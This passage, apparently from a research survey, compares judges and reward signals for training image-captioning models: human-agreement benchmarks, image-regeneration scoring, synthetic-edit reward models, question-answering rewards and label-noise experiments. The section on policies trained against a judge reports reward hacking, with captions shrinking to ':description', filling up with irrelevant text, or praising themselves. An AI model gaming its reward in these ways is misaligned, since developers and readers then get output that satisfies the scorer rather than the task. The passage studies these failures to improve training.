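| GPT-4o | 0.628 | 0.557 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o with a human caption | 0.627 | 0.560 | 0.94 |
| Choose the longer caption | 0.585 | 0.521 | 0.71 |
| METEOR | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.79 |
| CIDEr | 0.384 | 0.387 | -0.28 |
| CLIPScore | 0.325 | 0.355 | -0.57 |

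METEOR, like CIDEr, compares a caption with human references, but it also accepts synonyms. Models whose captions people liked tended to score lower on CLIPScore.

GPT-4o's agreement with an annotator was within 6 percentage points of a second annotator's, but a rule of always choosing the longer caption was within 10. A caption model trained on that rule would just write longer captions, so agreement on individual pairs is a weak test of whether a judge is safe to use as a reward.

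The ranking of models is a better test because scattered errors cancel out, leaving the consistent ones. METEOR's estimates of the models' win rates were off by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4o. Even a judge that ranks models well may have biases that show up only when a policy trains against it, since none of the models in CapArena had been trained on its scores.

A fixed judge removes the differences between annotators by weighing the criteria the same way for every caption. CapArena's judge prompt resembles its human guidelines, so precision and informativeness decide the result. The judge would need a different prompt to reflect a blind shopper's priorities.

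### Redrawing the image from its caption

*MMGenBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) scores a caption by using a text-to-image model to generate a new image from it and another model to measure how similar that image is to the original. The benchmark's current version compares this score with more recent judges on 1,000 caption pairs from six models. Nine annotators judged each pair.

The score matched the majority on 90.0% of pairs. GPT-5.5 matched it on 82.1% and changed its answer on 67 pairs when the captions swapped places. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it on 80.0% and changed its answer on 95 pairs. A simpler score that compares the image directly with the caption, without redrawing the image, matched the majority on 60.7%.

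Agreement depended on how far apart the two captions scored:

| Gap between the scores | Pairs | Matched the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or less (counted as a tie) | 76 | 72.4% |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 142 | 83.8% |
| 0.03 to 0.05 | 117 | 84.6% |
| More than 0.05 | 665 | 94.3% |

Annotators disagreed much less on these pairs than on CapArena's. The score also matched 88.3% of individual votes, which together with the 90.0% implies that about 98% of votes went with the majority. The result is therefore weak evidence about pairs like the market captions, on which people disagree. The nine annotators were all computer science students, and most of the evidence comes from AI-generated images, though a smaller check on COCO photographs gave similar agreement (92.1% of votes).

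Huang and colleagues use the score to evaluate models, not to train them. As a reward, it would remove the variation between annotators but favor whatever an image generator can draw. When they changed one fact in a caption, such as a color or a count, the correct version scored higher only 71% of the time. That rose to 83% when two vision-language models confirmed that the generator had drawn that fact correctly.

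An image generator can also fill in details that the caption leaves out. If it usually draws shoppers in a market, a caption might get credit for shoppers it doesn't mention. Longer captions scored higher. For one model, the average similarity rose from 0.50 with a prompt for fewer than 20 words to 0.57 with a prompt for more than 60.

### A reward model without preference labels

Li and colleagues avoid human votes by making their own wrong captions. For example, a program changes "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". A small scoring layer on top of an existing vision-language model then learns to score the original higher. The two captions have the same style and nearly the same length, so the layer has to learn from the changed fact.

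Without that control, a model can learn the wrong thing from clean labels. The researchers also trained the layer to score human captions above machine-written captions of the same images. These labels were perfectly reproducible, but the layer apparently learned from them to recognize who wrote a caption. Its accuracy on a reward-model benchmark was 36%, below chance, and it consistently picked captions with more hallucinations.

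The edits remove annotator disagreement entirely, and they define quality as accuracy about facts such as color, number, size and position. No edit turns a caption about shoppers into one about a skylight, so the method provides no information about which of the two a reader would want.

Benchmark scores were also a poor guide to what the layer had learned. Versions trained on different subsets of the edits had almost the same accuracy on one benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%) but differed by 6.4 percentage points at recognizing hallucinations.

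To make the layer more useful for choosing captions, the researchers retrained it on 3,462 pairs of the model's own correct and incorrect responses. An automatic check labeled the responses. For captions, it flagged any mention of a common object that wasn't in the image. When the new layer picked the best of 16 captions, the share mentioning such objects was 5.1 percentage points lower than when the model wrote its single most likely caption. But the layer reached only 61.5% accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark, while two versions trained on edited captions reached 66.9% and 68.2%.

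The lower benchmark score is unsurprising because most of the new pairs came from questions with a single correct answer and did not cover everything the benchmark tests. The fall in hallucination is less impressive than it looks, because the same check was used to label the training data and measure the result. That check covers only a fixed list of objects, so it would not detect a wrong color or an invented relationship.

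Choosing among finished captions also leaves the policy unchanged. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained the policy with DPO on pairs of its own captions. The share of captions mentioning absent objects fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when a version trained on edited captions chose the pairs, to 41.4% with the retrained layer, and to 41.2% with random pairs. Training on random pairs thus achieved more than half of the largest improvement, so reporting only the drop from 44.6% to 39.0% would have greatly overstated the reward's value.

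### When the policy trains against a judge

In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained the same small vision-language model with two judges. The first, UnifiedReward, is a reward model trained on many short captions written for image generation. It gave high scores to short captions, and the policy's captions shrank until they read only ":description". The second judge, a copy of the vision-language model, scored long captions higher, and the policy learned to add passages that had little to do with the image.

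In a similar experiment in *RubiCap*, small policies trained on a general quality score learned to praise their own captions instead of describing the image. None of these failures involves annotator disagreement. A judge can give very consistent scores and still reward the wrong feature.

More gradual changes are harder to spot. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tracked both hallucinations and missing facts during training. Rewards based on one score for the whole caption quickly reduced hallucinations, but partly because the policy left out more facts. Comparing individual claims with those in a reference caption gave developers more control. They still have to choose between a version of this reward that kept missing facts low and one that steadily reduced hallucinations without many more omissions.

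Rewards that require visible evidence can also conflict with what people like. *BalCapRL* (2026) rewards content that a reader could point to in the image, and acknowledges that this may undervalue reasonable inferences. In CapArena's mural example, the winning caption suggested that the figure might be a deity. A strict visible-evidence rule would probably give more credit to the losing caption's mention of long dark hair and a blue robe.

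### Rewarding captions that answer questions

Xing and colleagues developed CapRL to avoid a general quality score. In this method, mentioned earlier, a language model answers questions about an image by reading only its caption. *CapWAP* (2020) had already rewarded captions for containing the answers to questions, and allowed the model reading them to indicate that there was no answer.

CapRL works in four steps:

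1. A large vision-language model writes multiple-choice questions about each image.
2. A smaller one answers them with and without the image. A question stays only if the model gets it right with the image and wrong without it.
3. The policy writes several captions for the image, and a language model uses each caption to answer a sample of the questions, with the options in random order.
4. The reward is the share of correct answers.

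Rewarding captions for answering questions about the image removes variation in taste, because each question has one accepted answer. But it assumes that a good caption contains whatever the question writer thought to ask about. A long caption can mention both the shoppers and the skylight in an image, and so answer questions about either. The reward therefore suits detailed descriptions but doesn't help a policy choose what to put in a single sentence.

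CapRL raised the average score from 39.9 to 48.3 on a set of benchmarks that test whether a model can answer questions from the caption alone. The policies trained with UnifiedReward and with the self-judge reached 38.4 and 42.5. This comparison favors CapRL because the test is so similar to its reward.

Xing and colleagues used CapRL's captions to train new vision-language models, which had an average benchmark score of 59.9, compared with 57.1 for models trained on an existing set of captions of the same images. For a later version, CapRL++, Yang and colleagues reported that the score for how much of the image the captions covered rose from 59.3 to 73.7, while the score for factual accuracy rose only from 79.3 to 80.5.

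Lu and colleagues offer a likely explanation. A question-based reward does not penalize hallucinations that no question covers. Question writers tend to ask about obvious things and overlook small details and relationships. *CCCaption* (2026) associates reinforcement learning for captions with wordiness and severe hallucinations. It rewards completeness and correctness together.

The later version of CapRL uses more than one model to write the questions, so that one model's tendencies matter less. It also reduces the reward for very long captions, but the penalty starts at 2,048 tokens, well over a thousand words, so it prevents only extreme cases.

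Neither change involves the people who will read the captions. Developers could involve them by collecting questions from blind readers or shoppers and using the same training method. These readers would disagree about which questions matter, so developers would have to decide how often to ask each one.

### Experiments that vary the noise

To show that more reliable labels produce better captions, an experiment has to vary only their reliability. CapRL includes a small test of this kind, although the noise comes from a language model, not from people. The average score on five benchmarks was 47.3 with one sampled question per caption, 48.4 with four, and 48.3 with eight. The untrained model scored 40.6, so even the noisiest reward produced most of the improvement. The gain of about one point from sampling more questions could be partly chance.

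This fits the policy gradient formula, in which random errors average out over many captions but a consistent bias does not. A bias toward short captions ruined the policy trained with UnifiedReward.

Two experiments outside captioning deliberately flipped preference labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) studied language models and made flips depend on features of each pair. Accuracy at predicting preferences fell sharply as more labels were flipped, and ordinary DPO was among the worst-affected methods. *DenseDPO* (2025) studied video generation and flipped 20% or 40% of its labels at random. All quality measures fell, and training on half as many labels gave clearly better results than training with 40% of them flipped.

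The second result is expected on statistical grounds. If a share e of votes flips at random, each vote keeps at most (1 - 2e)² of its Fisher information about the underlying choice probability. That limit is 36% when a fifth of the votes flip and 4% when two-fifths do, whereas halving the number of votes leaves 50% of the total information.

Some training methods try to limit the damage. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (2025) combines DPO with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, and adjusts the balance between the two to the amount of noise in the data. This could help with careless votes on captions. But random flips are a poor model of annotators who want different things, because they affect clear and close pairs alike, while differences in taste mostly affect close pairs like the market captions and stay the same from one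 pair to the next. Like the reliability scores described earlier, a method built for random flips could remove a minority's preferences along with the mistakes.

Caption-Quality would allow a more direct test. Researchers could use each caption's average rating to simulate one, three or ten votes, train a policy on each set of votes as Sharma and colleagues did, and have new people judge the resulting captions. To test the effect of differences in taste, they would also need to know who cast each vote. They could then compare a policy trained on votes from a mixed group with policies trained on votes from people who want similar captions.
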